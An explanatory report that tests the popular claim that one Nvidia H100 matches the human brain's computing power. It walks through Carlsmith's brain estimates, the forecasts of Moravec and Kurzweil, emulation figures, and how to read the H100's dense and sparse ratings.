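# Comparing AI chips with the human brain: how the calculation is done, and what it shows about transformative AI

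## The claim and the quantities it compares

To compare an AI chip with the human brain, researchers take the chip's arithmetic speed from the manufacturer's specification sheet and estimate what speed would be enough to do what a brain does. They have made such comparisons since the 1970s, mostly to forecast when machines would match people. In the early 2020s, the estimate for the brain roughly equalled the listed speed of a single chip that a small company could afford.

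Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, rates its H100 at roughly 10^15 (a million billion) operations per second, and the chip costs about $30,000. The brain needs about the same number of operations per second. Many people conclude that the hardware for human-level AI already exists at an affordable price, and that only the software for transformative AI is missing.

The brain figure matches the central estimate of Joseph Carlsmith, who studied the question for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". In the full study, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) also warns against using that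 number to judge a particular chip, because the estimates assume that memory and communication never slow the arithmetic, and real computers are limited by both.

Popular versions of the claim are less guarded. In *A Person of Compute*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot, proposed a unit: "We will define one person of compute as 20 PFLOPS". That is 2 × 10^16 operations per second, twenty times Carlsmith's figure, and Hotz gives no source for it. One rack of 64 A100s, the H100's predecessor, provides that much, and Hotz put its price at about $250,000 "on a tight budget". *GPU Compute*, an essay in the newsletter The Chip Letter, goes from the price of an H100 to the question of "how many FLOPS performance does a human brain provide?" Marcus (2026), *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes an April 2024 remark in which Elon Musk guessed that the total compute of AI "will probably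 exceed all humans in 5 years", which presupposes some figure for the compute of one human.

### Operations and operations per second

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Computers store floating-point numbers as a set of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures its rate. A chip that sustained 10^15 FLOP/s for a day would do about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. The prefixes tera, peta and exa mean 10^12, 10^15 and 10^18, so 10^15 FLOP/s is one petaFLOP/s.

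A rate of computation and a total amount of computation are easy to confuse, partly because many writers use "FLOPS" for both. Hotz's "person" is a rate of 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. He also measures the training of AI models in person-years, and a person-year is a total, equal to that rate sustained for a year, or about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Training Meta's language model LLaMA took about two person-years, since it used 2,048 A100s at their rated speed for about 500 hours.

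A brain estimate is an estimate of how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. It is not a count of operations inside the brain, and it does not assume that neurons do anything like floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith compares this to planning a bridge when only one such bridge exists. If the existing bridge is brick, counting its bricks gives a number that is certainly enough, though a better design might need far fewer. If it is steel, one can still calculate how many bricks would do the same job, but there is no clear answer to how many bricks the steel bridge "equals".

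### What an AI chip is built to do

An accelerator is a chip that gives up some generality for speed at one kind of work. The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip that engineers first developed to draw images and later adapted to neural networks. A neural network consists largely of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights and adds up the products. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, arranged in a grid called a matrix. It needs about two million FLOP to process one set of inputs, because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition.

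Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another's results, so thousands of arithmetic units can work on them at once. A chip can also apply the same weights to many sets of inputs together by multiplying one matrix by another, so it does not have to fetch the weights from memory for each set. The H100 has special circuits for matrix multiplication, called tensor cores.

Because of this specialisation, a chip's speed depends on what it is calculating. The Chip Letter gives the H100 only 26 teraFLOP/s at the high-precision arithmetic common in scientific simulation. Matching the supercomputer Frontier at that arithmetic would take about 46,000 H100s, costing $1.38 billion, while Frontier's quoted price is about $600 million. For machine learning, the H100s have the advantage.

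Precision here means how many bits the chip uses to represent each number. The FP64 format uses 64 bits, BF16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, so the chip can process more of them per second. The arithmetic is less accurate, but neural networks tolerate a good deal of inaccuracy. The Chip Letter estimated that 550,000 H100s would add 14 exaFLOP/s of computing in 64-bit arithmetic, or 400 exaFLOP/s, almost 30 times as much, in a 32-bit format that the tensor cores handle. The H100's rating of about 10^15 FLOP/s is for 16-bit arithmetic.

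### Running, training and transforming the world

Running an AI system means using it once it is finished, for instance to label a photograph or answer a question. Training means producing the system by having a network process examples repeatedly while a learning procedure adjusts its weights. Training can take far more computation than running the system once. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image and needed about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as many. A chip that actually delivered 10^15 FLOP/s would classify the image in a hundred-thousandth of a second and complete the training in almost three hours.

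Running compute is a rate, measured in FLOP/s, while training compute is a total, measured in FLOP. The brain estimate is also a rate, so it is comparable to running compute. The distinction also matters for the word "software", which Carlsmith uses for trained models as well as handwritten code. If software includes a model's weights, part of the "missing" software can only be produced with a large amount of hardware.

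Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) uses the term for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A machine that matched the brain might change little if it cost more to run than a person's salary, and a cheap, easily copied system might change a great deal even if it fell short of the brain in many respects. The usual claim moves from matching the brain to transformative AI without an argument.

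### Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts

The comparison between AI chips and the brain comes from a graph by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He plotted how much computing power a fixed sum of money had bought in each year since about 1900, extended the curve, and looked for the point where it crossed a horizontal line marking an estimate of the brain's computing power. The vertical scale was logarithmic, so each equal step up the graph represented multiplication by the same amount.

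Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls starting in the 1970s with about 10^12 operations per second, based on a count of switching events in the brain. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he started instead from the retina, because he could compare its edge and motion detection with robot vision programs. He scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by number of neurons and got 10^13. A decade later he scaled by volume instead and got 10^14. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) gives this last figure as 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and expects cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. He set a target price of $1,000 because he reasoned that machines with human-like performance make economic sense only when they cost less than humans.

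The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil drew the same kind of graph with a higher line. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil (2005) estimated that 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to reproduce the functions of all brain regions, and that a simulation that included every connection between neurons would need 10^19. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. A timeline of his forecasts in the German trade paper Computerwoche puts that milestone in 2020.

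Hotz's price of $250,000 for 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which dates from 2023, allows a rough check.

| Forecast | Brain figure (operations per second) | Price of machine | Expected date | What that sum bought in 2023 (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 | 2020 to 2030 | 8 × 10^14 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s | 8 × 10^13 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | about 2023 | 8 × 10^13 |

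The check is crude. It uses peak ratings, ignores inflation and treats an instruction, a calculation and a FLOP as the same thing. At $30,000 for an H100, $1,000 buys only about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Still, Moravec's hardware forecasts hold up well. Katja Grace (2015) of the research group AI Impacts compared his curve with market prices halfway through the forecast period and found that 10^9 FLOP/s cost about $3, where the extended curve gave $1. The essayist Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the 1988 prediction "remarkably accurate". Kurzweil's price forecast missed by a factor of about 125, or some fourteen years if computing per dollar doubles every two years, as Hotz assumes. Kurzweil's figure for the brain was a hundred times Moravec's, but both men put the crossing in the same decade because Kurzweil expected computing to get cheaper much faster.

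Neither man thought hardware was enough. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes Kurzweil calling hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and the software of intelligence "even more critical". He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, since the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year. He forecast that computers would pass the Turing test (conversing so well that a judge cannot tell them from a person) by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil shows that understanding of software is growing fast in some sense, but doesn't compare its pace with that of hardware.

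Moravec answered in a published exchange with his critics. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that Moravec's examples of AI improving with faster machines, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they looked limited by processor speed. Other fields, he said, might be limited by how much their programs knew. Moravec replied that "under current circumstances" computer power was "the pacing factor for AI", and that engineers could find the software by trial and error, as evolution had. He also conceded that other bottlenecks would become prominent if a few researchers were given, say, 100 teraops overnight, which is 10^14 operations per second, his own figure for the brain.

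The software did arrive, largely by a route Moravec had not expected. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) retells in Chinese a 2026 interview in which he judged AI to be broadly on track but admitted surprise that neural networks had worked. He had imagined that people would design modules for particular abilities, whereas large language models develop their abilities by training on data. So Moravec was good at forecasting the price of computing but poor at forecasting how people would use it.

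The conclusion that only software is missing is older than any of these machines. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's doctoral adviser, held it when the computers available to AI researchers did about 10^6 operations per second. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he thought that present computers, "well enough programmed", could reach human-level intelligence, and doubted that a billion times the processing power would guarantee it with the ideas then current. In the 1998 exchange, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen reasoned from Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov. He guessed that reprogrammable chips could give an affordable computer Deep Blue's power, about 3 × 10^12 operations per second, for tasks other than chess, and concluded that "the hardware for human-level AI is available today". People have thus reached the same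 conclusion at 10^6, 3 × 10^12 and 10^15 operations per second, so the modern version is better founded only if its numbers are better.

### The steps of the calculation

One H100 has an advertised speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s and costs about $30,000. Compared with an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, the ratio is about one. This report calls any hardware that supplies 10^15 FLOP/s a "brain-equivalent". The term refers only to computing speed and does not imply that the hardware can do what a brain does. Testing the claim takes seven steps. The first four can change the ratio or the price, and the last three concern what the result means.

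1. Choose a brain estimate. Carlsmith finds anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, which by itself makes one H100 worth anything from a hundred brains to a hundredth of one.
2. Read the chip's peak rating, the highest rate it could reach in theory, and find out which number format and which method of counting operations it assumes.
3. Correct the rating for real use. Utilisation is the share of the peak that an actual workload achieves, and it depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units.
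4. Work out the price-performance, or computing speed per dollar, including the equipment around the chip and the alternative of renting.
5. Separate the FLOP/s needed to run a system from the FLOP needed to train it.
6. Check the brain figure against AI systems in use, whose computing needs and abilities people can observe directly.
7. Ask whether sufficient hardware, if the earlier steps establish it, really leaves software as the only thing missing.

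## Choosing a figure for the brain

Nobody has measured how many FLOP/s it would take to match the brain. Researchers infer a figure from counts of cells and signals, from machines that already do part of what the brain does, or from the physics of computing. Their answers differ enormously, in large part because they are answering different questions. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives the published range as 10^12 to 10^28, which means a single H100 equals a thousand brains at the low end and a ten-trillionth of a brain at the high end.

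### Enough, required and equivalent

Carlsmith counts a computer as matching the brain at a task if, given the same kind of input, it produces an equally good output in the same time. One of his examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. Another is reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week. The computer doesn't have to work the way the brain does or be conscious.

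A brain estimate is a claim that some number of FLOP/s is enough for every task a brain can do. The claim that this number is required is much stronger, because it means that no program could do those tasks with less. Studying the brain cannot establish this, because the brain is only one working example and shows at most that the minimum lies below a certain level. Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If so, the minimum is not far below what the brain uses, but Carlsmith did not investigate this.

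People also speak of the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain, but it is hard to say what they mean. They might mean the fewest FLOP/s needed to run a program that works the way the brain does, but that depends on how closely the program must resemble a brain. Requiring it to simulate every molecule is surely too strict, and requiring it to copy only the division of labour between the two hemispheres is surely too lax, but no standard in between stands out as the right one. They might instead mean the fewest FLOP/s needed by a program that human engineers could actually find, in which case the figure would depend on the engineers' abilities.

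### Counting signals between neurons

The method Carlsmith trusts most, which he calls the mechanistic method, starts from the brain's parts. A neuron receives signals from other neurons at contact points called synapses. When its voltage crosses a threshold, it fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to its synapses with other cells. What happens inside a neuron can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the neuron sends out, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

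The main calculation multiplies three factors:

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Average spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP for each spike through a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| **Product, in FLOP/s** | **10^13** | **10^17** |

Carlsmith estimates the number of synapses by multiplying 100 billion neurons, rounded up from about 86 billion, by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. The neuron count is fairly reliable, but synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death.

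The estimate of the average firing rate rests mainly on the brain's energy supply, because spikes use a lot of energy. Lennie (2003) calculated from that supply that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, average about 0.16 spikes per second. Using assumptions that all understate the energy needed for a spike raised the answer only to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrode recordings often give higher rates, up to about 10 per second, but they tend to pick out the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire at all. If the true average were 10, the top of the range would rise tenfold. Neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, but an average that high looks very unlikely, which is a good reason to distrust the many older brain estimates that assumed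 one of that order.

The FLOP per spike is the least certain of the three factors. One FLOP is enough if a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount (the strength, or "weight", of the synapse), since a computer can do that with one addition. But the effect builds up and fades over some milliseconds. Sarpeshkar (2010) allowed 40 FLOP for this, and Carlsmith used 100 to leave a margin.

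The calculation also counts no FLOPs for a synapse when no spike is arriving. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, even one FLOP per update gives 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith lists this choice first among the ways his range could be too low.

A model must also work out when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, so this looks negligible, but a simulation may have to recalculate each neuron's state a thousand times a second while spikes arrive at a given synapse only once a second or less. The cost depends on how detailed the model of the neuron is:

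| Model of a neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 | 1 ms | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10^17 |

The Hodgkin-Huxley equations describe the flow of ions through the cell membrane. Carlsmith thinks they are more detailed than necessary and uses the computation they require as his upper figure. He bases this partly on simpler models' success in predicting when neurons fire, but their record is mixed. The model in Brette and Gerstner (2005) predicted 96% of the spikes of a detailed computer model to within two milliseconds. Another simple model, reported in Gerstner and Naud (2009), predicted about 60% of the spikes of a real pyramidal cell (the main type of neuron in the cortex) in a dish. The first result is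 weak evidence about real cells because it shows agreement between two models. It is also unknown how accurate a model must be to perform the brain's tasks, since no one can say what task most circuits perform.

### Learning and the slower signals

The brain rewires itself as it works, and learning a new task is itself one of the things it can do, so an estimate has to pay for learning. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse, the same ceiling as for transmission, and his range stays where it was. (Strictly, adding transmission, firing and learning would give 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He drops the factor of three as false precision.)

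The allowance comes from proposed learning rules. Under a Hebbian rule, a synapse changes strength according to the activity of the cells on either side of it, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains artificial neural networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Learning also probably uses less energy than ordinary signalling, because signalling accounts for more than half the energy used in the cortex. Some of the changes are also slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the tiny spines that carry synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks.

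Still, nobody knows how the brain learns. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, suggested that it may adjust its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the membrane, as well as its synapses. Ion channels far outnumber synapses, so this would require more computation. Carlsmith counts learning among the biggest uncertainties in the method, but does not accept ignorance alone as a reason to raise the figure. That seems right for a best guess, but it would be a poor rule for setting a safe upper limit.

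Brains also signal in other ways. Neuropeptides, large molecules that drift between cells, act slowly and on whole groups of neurons, and a neuron may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of them. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons, though scientists long believed there were ten times as many. Even if each glial cell required as much computation as a neuron, glia would at most double the total, and by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron. Electrical synapses, which join some neurons directly, could add more. They pass signals continuously, so a model might have to update them every millisecond, and they would then account for most of the computation unless they were about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists tend to treat them as minor.

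### Computation in the dendrites

The best evidence for a much higher figure concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input. Dendrites can produce spikes and combine nearby inputs in ways other than addition, whereas simple models treat them as wires that carry every signal to the cell body to be added up. Moore and colleagues (2017) recorded dendrites in living animals and found spikes there five to ten times as often as in the cell body. Spikes use energy, so the dendritic ones presumably serve some function.

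Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) tried to find out how complicated a single neuron's computation is. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of one pyramidal cell and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. A good match required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the local voltage and lasts a long time. When the researchers removed the receptors' contribution, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

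The deep network does about 10 million multiplications, each paired with an addition, for every millisecond of the cell's activity. That is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. By this estimate, one H100 could simulate about 50,000 neurons in real time, which is fewer than a honey bee has.

There are several reasons not to adopt that figure. The network is only the smallest that Beniaguev and colleagues found, and they expected that smaller ones would work. It also reproduces the exact voltage and the timing of individual spikes, which the brain's tasks may not need. Multiplying by 10^11 is too generous as well, because about 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small cells with few synapses. Applying the same amount of computation per cell to only the roughly 16 billion neurons of the cortex gives about 3 × 10^20.

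A more basic objection is that the computation needed to predict a system is not the same as the computation the system can perform. For example, predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't be used to run a supercomputer's calculations. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed training a living cortical neuron to do a task that such a network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence that simple models miss something large. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

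Dario Amodei, another adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time, argued that the branching shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding up the inputs takes 1,000 FLOP and turning the sum into an output takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, each of which sums its own 100 inputs and transforms the result before passing it on, the total rises to only 1,120. Because the branches form a tree, there cannot be more transformations than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

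Carlsmith points out a gap in the argument. It compares two models that both process every input at every time step, whereas his own estimate counts computation only when a spike arrives. If a computer must recalculate each branch every millisecond, 100 branches per neuron could multiply his estimate by 100. He says dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to model when neurons fire. The case for 10^21 is weak, but a hundredfold increase over the simplest models would not be surprising, and the top of his range already allows for it.

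### Scaling up from machines that see

The functional method avoids these questions about mechanism. It takes an artificial system that performs the function of part of the brain and scales up the computation it needs to the whole brain. Moravec's estimate from the retina is the classic example. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying information about a small patch of the scene. Moravec assumed ten updates a second per patch and 100 calculations per update, the number his robot vision programs needed to detect an edge or a movement. This gives 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, volume, energy or synapses, so the estimate for the brain is between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations per second.

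The retina detects edges and movement, but it also anticipates where a moving object will be, for example, and adapts to changes in brightness. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the actual spikes that retinal cells send to the brain. Scaled up to a full retina, two such networks would need about 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling from the retina to the whole brain then gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. The retina figures are at least 10,000 times Moravec's. Part of the gap comes from functions he left out, but he was also estimating the computation needed for a task, whereas the newer networks reproduce the exact signals of the cells that perform it.

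Estimates from the visual cortex depend even more on guesswork. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier about as accurate as a person on a standard test, needs 10^9 FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then guesses what share of the visual cortex does comparable work, and how much larger the classifier would have to be to handle unfamiliar images as well as people do. His guesses for the whole brain range from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. He compares the exercise to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?", and treats the result as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not much too low.

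The engineer Eric Drexler made several comparisons of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic capacity. One used a speech recogniser that needed about 10^9 FLOP/s. If the brain devotes at least a thousandth of its capacity to recognising speech, its total capacity is at most 10^12 FLOP/s. A similar comparison with Google's translation system gave 10^13. These estimates depend on the assumed share and on the assumption that the machine does the whole human task, but a recogniser that turns sound into text does not understand the conversation.

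### The limit set by energy

Physics offers a check that needs little knowledge of neurons. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, equal to *kT* ln 2. Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 K, this comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most

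20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

Converting this into FLOP/s requires knowing how many bits each operation erases. An ordinary 8-bit FLOP turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least 8 bits. At 8 bits per FLOP, an ideal computer running on the brain's energy supply could do about 10^21 FLOP/s. An efficient version of today's multiplier circuits erases about 512 bits per operation, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

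None of this strictly limits how many FLOP/s a computer needs to match the brain. A computation can avoid erasing bits if each step keeps enough information to be run backwards, so in theory the brain could compute a great deal while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith doubts that it does, because its machinery is so wasteful by this standard, with a single spike in the cortex releasing more than ten billion times the Landauer minimum. Christiano was very confident that the brain uses at least ten molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, for anything as useful as a FLOP. The brain consumes at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules per second, which would limit it to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. This argument seems stronger than the one from Landauer's principle, and barely depends on that principle.

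The dendrite figure of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s exceeds the energy limit. At 8 bits per FLOP, it would erase 1.6 × 10^22 bits per second, more than twice what the brain's power supply allows, so neurons can't be doing that arithmetic in the ordinary way. The fitted networks may just be a clumsy description of cells that do something that takes less energy. Or neurons may get complicated results from their own physics using almost no energy, while a digital chip could get the same results only by doing a lot of calculation.

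### How sure Carlsmith is

Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the probability that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. The second figure is a million times the first. Anyone who wants to be 90% sure of having enough hardware therefore cannot rely on 10^15, the figure used in the popular comparison.

These are Carlsmith's personal degrees of belief. His training is in philosophy, and he consulted more than 30 experts but found no consensus. He warns that how he came to interview them may have favoured low figures. He found the arguments for low figures more persuasive than those for high ones. For example, groups of thousands of neurons often behave as if they had only about ten independent variables, so a model might not need to represent each cell. He also notes that it is generally easier to show that a figure is enough than to show that it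 is required.

### Emulating a brain and matching its performance

Most of the largest published figures are estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain, that is, to copy its parts in a computer accurately enough to reproduce its behaviour. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, gives estimates for several levels of detail. AI Impacts reports that participants in a workshop the two held considered three of these levels most plausible. A network of spiking neurons would need 10^18 FLOP/s. Tracking the electrical state of each part of each neuron would need 10^22, and tracking the cell's chemistry as well would need 10^25. The paper's full list runs from 10^15, for a model of groups of neurons, to 10^43, for a model of the random behaviour of single molecules.

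Emulating the brain doesn't require a theory of how it thinks, but without one the computer has to calculate everything that might matter. Man-made computers, where the right answer is known, are examples of how much extra computation this can involve. The V100, an Nvidia chip two generations older than the H100, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. When enthusiasts simulated the 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, transistor by transistor, the simulation ran at a thousandth of the original's speed on a computer with a clock a thousand times faster.

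Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, bases his lower figure on this point in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. In December 2025 Byrnes added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3-megahertz processor. A perfectly faithful emulator struggled to keep pace on a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times faster, but emulators good enough to play the games had run on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

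Byrnes starts from the mechanistic method but uses lower figures. He estimates 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second, instead of 10^13 to 10^15, and allows one FLOP for each. He supports the one-FLOP figure with a proposed account of dendrites in which they do little more than simple logical operations. This gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, which he considers more than enough, because engineers who understood the brain's learning methods could program them directly instead of imitating neurons. He guesses that this would save another factor of 100 or so, but acknowledges that he doesn't justify that number. He gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run a system as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, assuming that someone already knows how to build the system and has spent years making it efficient.

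The median guess on the forecasting site Metaculus was higher. At the time, it was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s from 108 forecasters, for AI on a par with humans five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes suspects they were allowing for less efficient programs. If so, they were estimating what engineers would probably end up using, whereas he was estimating what a good program would need.

The console and the microprocessor show that copying parts can waste a great deal of computation, but not how much of the brain's detail is unnecessary. Engineers design transistors so that almost nothing about them matters except whether they are on or off, while neurons evolved without any such requirement. An estimate can also be too low if it is based on a model that would not work. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of Carlsmith's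 study, no one had still built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations, and a lack of FLOP/s did not seem to be the main obstacle.

### The effect on the H100 comparison

The FLOP/s figure chosen for the brain determines how many H100s, each rated at 10^15 FLOP/s and costing $30,000, are needed to match it.

| Brain figure | FLOP/s | H100s | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
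| Byrnes, more than enough | 10^14 | one tenth | $3,000 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 1 | $30,000 |
| Carlsmith, top of plausible range | 10^17 | 100 | $3 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10^18 | 1,000 | $30 million |
| Carlsmith, over 90% likely to be enough | 10^21 | 1 million | $30 billion |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10^22 | 10 million | $300 billion |
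| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemical detail | 10^25 | 10 billion | $300 trillion |

The emulation figures are the wrong ones to use for a claim about matching what people can do. A reasonable middle value is 10^15, which keeps the ratio at one chip to one brain. Across Carlsmith's plausible range, enough computing power to do a brain's arithmetic costs between $300 and $3 million. A medium-sized company could still afford the higher figure, but most people who might want to try could not.

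## Reading a chip's rated speed: sparsity and number formats

Nvidia publishes many speeds for the same chip, and the highest is more than a hundred times the lowest. For the H100 SXM, the version that goes into large AI servers, Nvidia lists a top speed of 3,958 teraFLOP/s, almost four times the 10^15 FLOP/s (1,000 teraFLOP/s) used in the popular comparison.

The difference comes from halving the figure twice. The asterisk beside 3,958 means that the figure assumes sparsity, a method of skipping multiplications by zero. *H100* (2026), a guide to the chip from the university computing service Tübingen ML Cloud, notes that the asterisked values are half as large without sparsity. Nvidia (2024) says the same in a footnote to a datasheet with earlier, rounded figures. Halving 3,958 gives 1,979 teraFLOP/s in FP8, the 8-bit format. The chip runs at half that speed in the 16-bit format BF16, which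 gives 989 teraFLOP/s.

| Number format | Printed rating (teraFLOP/s) | Dense rating (teraFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 3,958, sparse | 1,979 |
| BF16 | 1,979, sparse | 989 |
| TF32 | 989, sparse | 495 |
| FP32 | 67 | 67 |
| FP64 | 34 | 34 |

A dense rating counts only operations that the chip performs. With TF32, the chip reads 32-bit numbers but multiplies them at lower precision. Both 1,979 and 989 appear twice in the table with different meanings, so interpreting either number requires knowing its format and whether the rating is dense or sparse.

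It is easy to pick the wrong rating. The Chip Letter's estimate that 550,000 H100s would supply 400 exaFLOP/s in a 32-bit format matches the sparse TF32 rating of 756 teraFLOP/s for the slower PCIe version of the H100. The dense total would be about 208 exaFLOP/s. The newsletter's FP64 figure of 26 teraFLOP/s is also for the PCIe card, so it is lower than the 34 teraFLOP/s in the table.

### How the hardware gives 989

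Engineers calculate a peak rating from the design of the chip instead of measuring it. According to Nvidia (2022), the H100 SXM has 132 processing blocks with four tensor cores each, which makes 528 tensor cores. In 16-bit arithmetic, each tensor core does 512 multiplications per tick of the clock and adds each product to a running sum, which makes 1,024 FLOP per tick. The clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second:

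528 × 1,024 × 1.83 × 10^9 ≈ 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

In FP8, each tensor core does twice as many operations per tick as in BF16. Ordinary FP32 arithmetic runs outside the tensor cores, on 16,896 simpler units that each do one multiplication and one addition per tick. At 1.98 billion ticks a second, that comes to 67 teraFLOP/s. A program that can't be arranged as matrix multiplication is therefore limited to roughly a fifteenth of the BF16 rating.

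### Sparsity

The H100's sparse ratings assume a pattern called 2:4 sparsity. Software divides a network's weights into groups of four and sets at least two in each group to zero. The chip stores the other two with their positions and multiplies them only by the matching inputs. Suppose the weights are 0.7, 0, 0 and −0.2. Dense arithmetic takes four multiplications, two of them by zero, while the sparse method takes two and gets the same sum. The layer finishes in half the time. Nvidia's sparse rating counts all four multiplications, but the chip still performs no more than 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

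The dense rating is the right one for a comparison with the brain. Carlsmith's main estimate leaves out idle synapses, so using the sparse rating, which includes multiplications the chip skips, would count skipped work for the chip but not for the brain.

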